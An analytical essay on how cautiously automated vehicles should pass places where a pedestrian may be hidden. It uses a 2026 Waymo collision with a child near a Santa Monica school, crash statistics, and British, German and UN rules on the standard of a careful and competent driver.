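The collision happened at about 8:30 am on 23 January in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the Waymo had just let a passenger out at a stop sign in front of an elementary school. It then turned left onto 24th Street and drove north with nobody inside. Five vehicles were queuing for the stop sign in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h), braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

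The *ODI Resume* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, gives a slightly different account. It describes the SUV as double-parked and notes other double-parked vehicles, other children and a crossing guard nearby. The NTSB's version came later and draws on video from the school and the car, so it is probably more reliable about where the vehicles were. In both accounts, the car was passing stopped vehicles near a school at drop-off time.

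Waymo contacted NHTSA the same day and published its own account, *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) quotes the main claims. Waymo says the software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked hard, from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph.

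### The speed limit and the investigations

The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, 8 mph above the car's speed. But a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. Newton, in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, a local news article, infers that the car was probably speeding moments before. This inference is reasonable, because at a steady 17 mph the car would have left the school zone 1.6 seconds before the impact.

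It doesn't follow, because the car had recently turned from a stop sign and may still have been accelerating. A car leaving the zone at exactly 15 mph could have reached 17 mph before it had to brake with gentle acceleration of less than 1 metre per second squared. The preliminary report doesn't give the speed at the boundary. Newton also says the NTSB found that the car did not behave recklessly, but the preliminary report contains no such finding, and the agency has not yet determined the probable cause.

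NHTSA opened its own investigation on 28 January, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles, to examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the young pedestrians nearby. It asked Waymo how its cars identify school zones, how they detect children and groups of children, and what relevant design changes it had made in three years or planned for the next 120 days. The answers to these questions are missing from the public copy of Waymo's reply, so readers can't tell from it whether the company changed its software after the collision.

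*Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times on recalls that Waymo announced on 20 November 2026, mentions both investigations but still gives no outcome for either. The recalls concern closed motorway lanes and junctions where an officer directs traffic, and have no stated connection with the Santa Monica collision.

### Waymo's attentive driver

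According to *Waymo pitted its autonomous vehicles against a virtual superhuman driver*, a news article on the model's release in 2022, Waymo's benchmark is an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the road, rather than an average motorist. Waymo calls this benchmark NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict".

The model has to predict when such a person would respond and what they would do. It treats a response as the result of surprise. The driver expects something, for instance that the lane ahead will stay clear, and then sees evidence against it. The faster that evidence builds up, the sooner the driver reacts. The model then simulates the kind of braking or steering that people manage in emergencies. Waymo's researchers based the response times on recordings of real crashes and near-crashes.

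This is a demanding standard for reactions, since many real drivers are tired, drunk or looking at a phone. In Waymo's 2022 simulations of reconstructed fatal crashes, the modelled driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions it had to respond to, and Waymo's software avoided 75%.

For Santa Monica, the model put the human driver's impact speed at 14 mph. The Robot Report noted in January that this was difficult to verify because Waymo had released no video, but the figures can at least be checked against each other. If both drivers brake at 7 metres per second squared, the car slowed over about 3.6 metres before the impact and the modelled driver would have slowed over about 1.3. At 17 mph, a car covers the 2.3-metre difference in about 0.3 seconds, so the modelled driver would have started braking about 0.3 seconds after the software did. That is a believable advantage for a computer over an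 alert human.

Those 0.3 seconds matter to a child's safety because an impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. If Waymo's figures are right, the car reacted well once it could see her.

### Reacting well and approaching slowly enough

"In this same situation" implies that the modelled driver is already travelling at 17 mph when the girl appears. The comparison therefore tests how well the car responded to a child it could see, but it can't show whether 17 mph was a sensible speed for passing a queue that might be hiding a child. NHTSA's question about "appropriate caution" covers both the response and the approach speed.

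The next table varies the approach speed. It assumes that both the software and the human brake at 7 metres per second squared, with the software starting 0.3 seconds after the girl appears and the human 0.6 seconds after. With these delays, Waymo's figures imply that she came into view about 5.9 metres ahead. The first two rows use Waymo's figures, and the other three are calculated for a child who appears at the same distance.

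| Driver | Approach speed | Speed at impact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo's software | 17 mph | Just under 6 mph |
| Attentive human | 17 mph | 14 mph |
| Attentive human at the speed limit | 25 mph | 25 mph |
| Attentive human who slows for the queue | 12 mph | Stops in time |
| Waymo's software at the school-zone limit | 15 mph | Stops in time |

The same attentive human can do much worse than the software or better than it, depending only on her approach speed. At 25 mph she reaches the child before she begins to brake, but at 12 mph she stops in time despite her slower reactions.

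The result for the software at 15 mph doesn't depend on the assumed delay or braking rate, as long as the car brakes the same way from both speeds. A car that has slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph needs only a little more distance to stop, and travelling about 1 mph slower would have provided it. The published speeds are rounded, so this isn't a reconstruction, but it suggests that a car obeying the speed limit in force 40 feet earlier would have stopped in time.

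Hindsight makes the case for slowing look stronger than it was. Waymo has to choose a speed for every queue outside every school, and on most passes nobody steps out. A defender of 17 mph could say that the car was already well below the limit and the girl had only minor injuries. Next time, another child might appear from 3 metres away, and then even 15 mph would be too fast.

But information available to the software suggested that children might be nearby. The car had just stopped in front of a school, and the vehicles it passed were waiting there at drop-off time. In the earlier example of a parked van, the expected-value rule recommended crawling once the probability of a child behind it rose above about 1 in 3,300. That probability could easily be higher for a queue of parents' cars than for an ordinary parked van, although somebody would have to measure it.

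More caution would also have caused unusually little delay. Passing five queuing vehicles, over about 35 metres, takes roughly two seconds longer at 12 mph than at 17, and this car had no passenger. Anyone driving behind it would have lost the two seconds, and perhaps the next customer would have too.

It isn't clear whether anyone chose 17 mph as a response to the queue. The car might have been holding that speed as a precaution or accelerating to 25 mph. Billy Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, says in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that the cars "are driving based on the rules of the road that we give them". NHTSA has asked Waymo for the car's planned paths and its predictions of where others would go. Investigators could use these to tell whether the software made any allowance for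 a child it hadn't seen.

### Which human

Measurement alone can't settle whether a vehicle is "at least as safe as a human", because someone must first choose which human is the benchmark. The people who drive past schools include a parent looking for a parking space, a commuter doing 35 mph and a teacher who knows that children jump out of the queue. Choosing one of them is a choice about how much protection children should get.

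The usual benchmark is the average driver, which has some merit because, if a robotaxi replaces a journey that an average person would have driven, the comparison shows what difference the replacement made. Riggs points out that Waymos keep to the speed limit, unlike many humans in a school zone, and that the collision would have been much more severe at a higher speed. The car compares very well with distracted and speeding drivers, the most persistent threat to children according to Leonora Camner, a local parent and road-safety advocate quoted in Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* (2026).

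But the average includes people whose driving society punishes, such as drunk drivers, who raise the crash rate and so give a company an easier target. Waymo's model of an attentive driver removes this problem for reaction times but leaves open what that driver expects to see. The model treats a response as the result of surprise, so a driver who already expects a child should be less surprised and respond sooner. Whoever applies the model near a school has to decide whether a good driver expects children there. Some laws refer instead to a careful and competent driver, which requires someone to judge how fast that driver would go.

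Even if everyone agreed on how to define the average driver, the human benchmark would not supply a rule for hidden pedestrians, because it only sets a maximum crash rate. Waymo's published figures put its rate of pedestrian crashes at 8% of the human rate. Waymo could therefore have its cars drive faster past every parked van, hit about twelve times as many pedestrians, and still meet the benchmark. Almost nobody would accept that as a reason to drive faster. People expect a car to avoid hitting a child when it easily can, however well human drivers do, and that expectation doesn't come from the benchmark.

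### What the crash rates show

Waymo's latest figures, which cover about 170 million driverless miles, show 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and 83% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated. An earlier peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, found 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

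The method is to divide the number of crashes by the miles driven and compare the result with a rate for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo says the peer-reviewed study did this separately for 11 types of crash. According to Pulse 2.0's *Waymo*, the company takes its crash data from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and publishes its methods so that others can check them. This makes the comparison more useful than an unsupported company claim, although Waymo's own researchers carried out the study.

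Waymo concedes that comparing automated and human driving is complicated. Human drivers don't report every minor crash, so researchers have to estimate how many go unreported. They also have to correct for robotaxis driving a different mix of streets and hours than the public. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a 92% difference, but both make the exact percentage uncertain.

Deaths are harder to compare because they are so rare. The United States has a little over one traffic death per 100 million miles driven, and fewer than one in five of the dead are pedestrians. We would therefore expect average drivers to kill less than one pedestrian over 170 million miles. If a fleet had no pedestrian deaths over that distance, that record alone would not show that its rate of pedestrian deaths was lower than theirs.

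Some measures of crash severity exclude pedestrians. Waymo publishes the share of its crashes in which the collision changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph, which usually means a dent or a scratch. It sensibly leaves collisions with pedestrians out of this figure, since a car can badly injure a child while hardly slowing down.

The 92% is also an average over all pedestrians, so injuries to a small group could rise even as the total falls. Suppose human drivers injure 100 pedestrians over some distance, including 10 children and 2 wheelchair users (the numbers are invented). A fleet with 92% fewer injuries would injure 8. If all 8 were wheelchair users, that group's injuries would have quadrupled. Injuries to children, a larger group in this example, would fall slightly even if all 8 were children.

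So a large enough reduction protects any group that makes up a large enough share of the injuries. It does not guarantee protection for small groups, or for children in particular places, such as a queue outside a school. Detectors tend to miss children more often than adults, which is a reason to publish separate figures for children, though there may be too few collisions with them yet for a reliable comparison. KQED found from federal records that the girl in Santa Monica was the second child a Waymo had made contact with.

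### Whether fewer injuries overall is enough

Safety researchers use the term positive risk balance for the requirement that automated driving cause less total harm than human driving. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, accept that net risk matters but argue that this requirement isn't sufficient. They say a company should also avoid transferring risk to vulnerable groups, prevent its cars from driving negligently, fix recurring dangerous behaviour, follow the industry's safety standards and address concerns about ethics and equity.

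The condition on transferring risk is the most relevant to a hidden pedestrian. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, 80 in vehicles and 20 on foot, and that autonomous vehicles would kill 50, 20 in vehicles and 30 on foot. The total halves, so the risk balance is positive. But while 60 fewer people would die in vehicles each year, ten more would die on foot, and pedestrians have not been asked to accept that added risk.

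Even if the risks balance out for adults who both ride and walk, they don't for a child who walks to school and whose parents can't afford robotaxis, because she faces the added danger and gets little of the protection.

Waymo's published figures don't show a transfer of this kind. Pedestrian crashes fell by a larger percentage than serious injuries overall, so pedestrians as a group seem to have gained at least as much as anyone else. Koopman and Widen's condition would still require the company to check smaller groups, and to keep checking as it moves to new cities or changes its software.

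Their condition on negligence doesn't depend on statistics. A human driver who hits a child while speeding past a school can't excuse himself by pointing to thirty years without an accident, and it is hard to see why a company should be able to excuse itself with its fleet's record. If 17 mph was too fast for that queue, it was too fast even if Waymo's cars prevented a hundred other injuries that month. The fleet's record is still relevant to whether the cars should be on the road at all.

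Waymo's fleet has low crash rates, but its cars have repeatedly passed school buses illegally, which is dangerous. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 23 such violations. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 to fix the problem, but The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations NHTSA is examining came after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. Passing a stopped school bus could kill a child, but the car usually hits nobody, so the behaviour would barely affect the crash rate before a death occurred.

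### The cost of waiting

Every extra condition could delay a technology that saves lives. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, compared allowing autonomous vehicles once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In most of their modelled scenarios the earlier start saved more lives, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands over several decades.

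Deaths caused by human drivers during a delay matter as much as deaths caused by robotaxis, and some of the victims are children. Waymo estimates that its fleet prevents about one serious-injury crash every eight days. If that is right, taking the fleet off the road for a year would lead to about 46 more such crashes. The Teamsters union, which also objects to robotaxis because they threaten its members' jobs, responded to the Santa Monica collision by asking California to suspend Waymo's permit indefinitely. The union would need to explain why the additional crashes were worth accepting.

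In the invented city, waiting a year would prevent 10 pedestrian deaths but lead to 60 more deaths in vehicles. Someone who decides by total deaths would refuse to wait. Someone who thinks pedestrians have a claim not to be put in more danger for other people's benefit might wait, at least for a while, but would have to say how many deaths in vehicles would be too many. The benchmark can't settle their disagreement, because both accept the same numbers.

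Kalra and Groves compared dates for allowing the vehicles, but a regulator can also change how and where the vehicles drive. School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo to suspend rides only at the times when children were arriving and leaving. This would avoid the harm of a complete suspension, but parents who gave up those rides might drive to school themselves, and Camner believes that more Waymos, along with better street design, would make the streets safer for children. Having the cars pass queues outside schools at 12 mph would keep the rides and add about two seconds each time. Because this would not delay the vehicles' introduction, the lives that a delay would lose are not a reason to reject it.

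## Laws that set the standard of driving

A company that can't get a rule for hidden pedestrians from crash statistics might look for one in the law. British legislation and a new United Nations regulation both use a human driver as the standard an automated vehicle must meet, and a German statute lists what the vehicle's accident-avoidance system must do. If these laws specify how cautiously a car must pass a place where someone may be hidden, lawmakers have already made any normative choice and engineers only have to comply.

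### Great Britain's careful and competent driver

Under the Automated Vehicles Act, which became law on 20 May 2024, the Secretary of State for Transport must find that a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally before it may do so on British roads. The Act defines travelling safely as travelling to an "acceptably safe standard", but this definition doesn't specify what is acceptable, so ministers must issue a Statement of Safety Principles. They must frame it so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and make the roads safer overall.

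The Department for Transport put a draft of the statement out for consultation in June 2026 (*Automated vehicles*). In its summary, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the law firm CMS gives the closing date as 9 September 2026 and expects the Act to be fully in operation in the second half of 2027.

Several of the ten draft principles apply to people the vehicle can't see, though none mentions them. Vehicles should predict potential hazards as well as detect existing ones, keep safe margins, and avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. They should also follow the Highway Code. It advises drivers to go slowly past parked vehicles, especially ice cream vans, because children may run out, but a developer must still choose the speed.

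The Department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but left it out, partly because the first British fleets will be too small to show whether they have met it. Such a target would not have specified a speed for passing a van.

The Secretary of State will use evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads to judge whether a vehicle behaves as a careful and competent driver would. After a collision, a regulator could use the same principles to decide whether to investigate or penalise the company.

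### Germany's accident-avoidance system

In 2017 a German government ethics commission published twenty rules for automated driving. Under the rule most relevant to a hidden pedestrian, designers should make vehicles drive defensively and with anticipation, posing as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. The commission also prohibited ranking victims by features such as age or sex, and offsetting one victim against another, but it thought general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable.

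The Act on Autonomous Driving, in force since July 2021, turned some of this into law. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, sets out its three requirements for the accident-avoidance system:

- It must be designed to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must give human life the highest priority.
- If it can't avoid harming one person or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics.

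The provisions on human life and personal characteristics apply only once some harm is unavoidable. When a car approaches a van that may be hiding a child, harm is still easy to avoid. Only the general duty to avoid and reduce harm therefore applies, and it does not specify a speed.

The vehicle must also obey the ordinary traffic code, which is more specific. Drivers must be able to stop within the stretch of road they can see. They must also drive in a way that rules out endangering children, older people and people who need help, in particular by slowing down and being ready to brake.

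The Act's ban on weighing people by personal characteristics doesn't seem to cover people the system fails to detect. A detector that misses more children than adults treats them unequally without weighing anyone's characteristics. Hölzer thinks engineers can reduce such differences but not remove them all, so policymakers must decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable.

The Federal Motor Transport Authority decides whether to approve a vehicle, and authorities in the German states decide where it may operate. The European Commission's (2022) rules for approving fully automated vehicles also require the manufacturer to document that its system is free from unreasonable safety risks. A company that sells such vehicles in Germany therefore has to judge which risks are reasonable.

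### The United Nations regulation

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a United Nations forum on vehicle standards had approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The vote took place on 24 June, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The forum approved two texts, each under a different treaty, and neither became binding that day.

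One is a regulation under a 1958 treaty. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can't enter into force before the end of January 2027. The other is a global technical regulation under a 1998 treaty, to which the United States belongs. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country then follows its own process and may decline to incorporate the text if it gives its reasons.

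The 1958-treaty regulation requires an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must support this with a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. At a meeting recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that both texts rely more on safety cases, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

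The general standard requires a car to allow for a hidden pedestrian if a competent and careful driver would. Under proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the manufacturer works out what that driver would do and should explain how it determines and applies the concept. The guidance would allow different approaches without treating any as better by default. A national approval authority then judges the result. Because countries that apply the regulation recognise one another's approvals, officials in one country may judge how a car treats pedestrians in another.

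An older UN regulation, for systems that keep a car in its lane, is more precise about emergencies. It requires the car to avoid a pedestrian crossing at up to 5 km/h, but only if the pedestrian is in plain view. Hölzer reports that it allows the car to swerve only if swerving is at least as safe as braking for everyone involved, doesn't cause another collision in the car's predicted path, and doesn't force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

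Hölzer concludes, much as Davnall does, that braking should be the default in a crash, partly because a car that swerves may encounter road users it hasn't detected. But neither argument settles what the approach speed should be.

### A speed for the parked van

The table uses the earlier example of a parked van, where a child could appear 7.5 metres ahead of the car on a street with a 50 km/h limit. The car again reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The table adds an imaginary careful human driver, who brakes just as hard but takes 1 second to react.

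| Speed past the van | Human driver | Automated car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 km/h | Hits the child at 50 km/h | Hits the child at 49 km/h |
| 30 km/h | Hits the child at 30 km/h | Hits the child at 22 km/h |
| 23 km/h | Hits the child at 20 km/h | Stops in time |
| 18 km/h | Just stops in time | Stops with 2.5 metres to spare |

If the careful and competent driver of the British Act would pass at 18 km/h, a car that only has to provide an equivalent level of safety may be able to pass at 23 km/h, because it can also stop in time at that speed. But the draft statement assesses behaviour, and a car that behaves like that driver would pass at 18 km/h.

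Choosing between 23 km/h and 18 km/h means deciding who benefits from the computer's quicker reactions. The higher speed saves the passengers time, while the lower speed gives the child a margin of safety. Observing careful drivers won't determine which speed to choose, because none of them has a computer's reaction time.

A careful and competent driver might not go as slowly as 18 km/h, either. A driving examiner might well pass a candidate who drove by at 30 km/h on a quiet afternoon, although at that speed neither the candidate nor the autonomous vehicle could stop in time for the child.

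In Germany, the duty to avoid and reduce harm favours the lowest speed, since slowing down further always makes a collision less likely or less severe. The Act also gives priority to human life, but only when harm is unavoidable. A designer might extend that priority to every small risk by arguing that a child's life outranks a passenger's delay, but the car would then again have to drive very slowly past every van.

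The German traffic code leaves a wide range of speeds open. At 50 km/h the car can satisfy the rule that it must be able to stop within the distance it can see, because the lane ahead is clear and the child is beside the lane. The duty to rule out danger to children favours a much lower speed, but only if it applies to a child nobody has seen. Courts have to decide when a driver should expect an unseen child, and the designer has to predict what they would decide about streets they have never considered.

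Two manufacturers could prepare safety cases under the UN regulation and choose very different speeds. One might model an attentive driver who passes at 50 km/h and doesn't expect a child, much like Waymo's modelled human driver, and show that its car does slightly better from the same speed. The other might include slowing down beside parked vehicles in its list of what careful drivers do, and choose 18 km/h. An approval authority could reject the first case, and probably should, since hitting a child at 49 km/h is little better than hitting one at 50. But to reject it, the authority would need its own view of what a careful driver expects behind a van.

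### Why the public should decide

A law that leaves this much open can still have an authority that an engineer's judgement lacks. The philosopher Norbert Paulo and the legal scholar Lando Kirchmair defend this idea in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025), the book Hölzer reviews. They write that "we the people have to decide who to save and who to kill", and they want broad public debate about how to distribute risk in traffic, informed by moral theory and what ordinary people think.

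Much of their argument about fatal dilemmas also applies to the parked van. A passenger can choose another taxi company, but the child behind the van has no dealings with the manufacturer and never agreed to its settings. She can't vote, but her parents can, and legislation gives them some say over how cars pass their street. In Britain anyone could respond to the consultation, with or without technical expertise. Lightwood (2026), the minister who launched it, reported on it to Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*.

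Legislation also makes it easier to hold someone to account. Voters can remove a minister who sets a reckless standard, but not a programmer who changes a cost function. A common rule also protects cautious companies. If one robotaxi firm passes vans at 40 km/h and gets its customers home sooner, its rivals will be tempted to do the same unless the law forbids it.

The argument is strongest where reasonable people disagree, as they do about this standard. When an earlier British government proposed holding self-driving vehicles to the standard of a competent and careful driver, 56% of respondents to its consultation were in favour and 39% were against. The British Law Commissions had found that all their respondents wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer.

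Someone who wants cars to pass vans at 18 km/h could accept a law that allowed 23 km/h, because her side was heard and can try to change the law later. She has no comparable reason to accept that speed if a manufacturer chose it.

It is hard to find out what the public thinks. Paulo and Kirchmair propose combining surveys with established moral theories, and using human rights to decide when these are inconclusive. They find surveys and theories inconclusive on age, for example, so they turn to the right to equality, which counts against favouring the young. Hölzer likes the method but notes that it doesn't specify how to balance public opinion against theory, and that human rights may rule out some policies without settling which one to adopt.

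Hölzer also found what looks like a serious mistake. Paulo and Kirchmair report that when a survey by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray let people choose equal treatment, 81.6% still preferred to save as many lives as possible. Hölzer writes that, according to the survey's supplementary data, 81.6% chose equal treatment and 17.9% chose to save more lives. If he is right, a legislature that relied on the book's figure to follow public opinion would have adopted the minority view.

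The book also has a gap concerning hidden pedestrians. When Paulo and Kirchmair defend trolley cases, they set aside the chance that an object is a human being, which they don't regard as the moral issue. Yet they advise legislators that "probabilities matter". Hölzer objects that useful legislation must address how much moral weight probabilities have before anything has happened, and how to compare injuries of different severity.

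Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving for Mercedes-Benz, so he has an interest in how manufacturers are regulated, but his objection is sound. In the case of a parked van, the public would mostly be deciding how to treat a small chance that someone is there. That is a reason to widen the public debate beyond dilemmas, but it doesn't justify leaving the decision to engineers.

### What legislation leaves open

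Legal philosophers call a term open-textured if its meaning is clear in ordinary cases but leaves others undecided. "Careful and competent" is an example. The British call for evidence produced no clear definition, and people in workshops for the Department for Transport often found the phrase ambiguous. For lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. That specifies a level of skill, but two trainee examiners could still disagree about the van.

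The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry group that represents car manufacturers, told NHTSA that it was also concerned about the requirement to match a competent and careful driver. It wants the UN text to state requirements that can be assessed and verified.

Legislators often have good reason to be vague. A fixed limit of 23 km/h past every parked vehicle would be needlessly slow on an empty industrial estate at night and perhaps too fast beside a playground. Legislators could be more precise without fixing a speed, for instance by specifying how far from a parked vehicle a car must expect a child. The standard IEEE 2846 is also open-ended, since it lists what developers must make assumptions about but leaves the values to others. Until somebody sets those values, the developer chooses them and an official or a court reviews the choice later.

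Countries may also reach different answers. China's representative told the UN drafting group that her country's regulation would build on the UN draft with additional and more detailed provisions. The draft British statement requires any comparison with human drivers to represent sober, attentive, law-abiding drivers in Great Britain. Some national differences may reflect facts, such as how often children play in the street, while others may reflect how much delay people will accept for a child's safety. A manufacturer that sells the same car in two countries can't tell from its sensor data which country is right about how much delay to accept.

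In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), a European Commission expert group recommended that vehicles adapt their behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, instead of expecting these road users to adapt to new dangers. The group also argued that a car's behaviour in an unavoidable crash can be ethical if it results from continuously distributing risk during ordinary driving in a way that improves safety and makes protection more equal.

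These recommendations favour slowing down at the van and count against assuming that a hidden child will stay where she is. But they aren't binding and don't specify how much to slow down. The British draft has a similar gap, because it requires developers to avoid a "disproportionate" increase in risk to pedestrians without specifying which increases are proportionate.

Even a precise law would rest on a normative choice. The Department for Transport prefers the careful and competent standard to a higher one because it considers this an appropriate balance between road safety and the benefits of introducing the vehicles soon. Respondents who wanted a higher standard could accept every fact in the consultation and still think the balance wrong. Similarly, if a parliament allowed cars to pass queues outside schools at 50 km/h, parents could sensibly object, and pointing out that the law permitted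 it would not answer their objection.

An engineer accused of imposing her own values can reasonably reply that she is following the law. That reply assumes that people should generally respect laws made through a fair procedure, which is itself a normative claim. Following the law also leaves some decisions to her company. The draft British statement describes its standard as a minimum, so a company whose cars could lawfully pass the van at 23 km/h would still have to decide whether they should pass it at 18 km/h.
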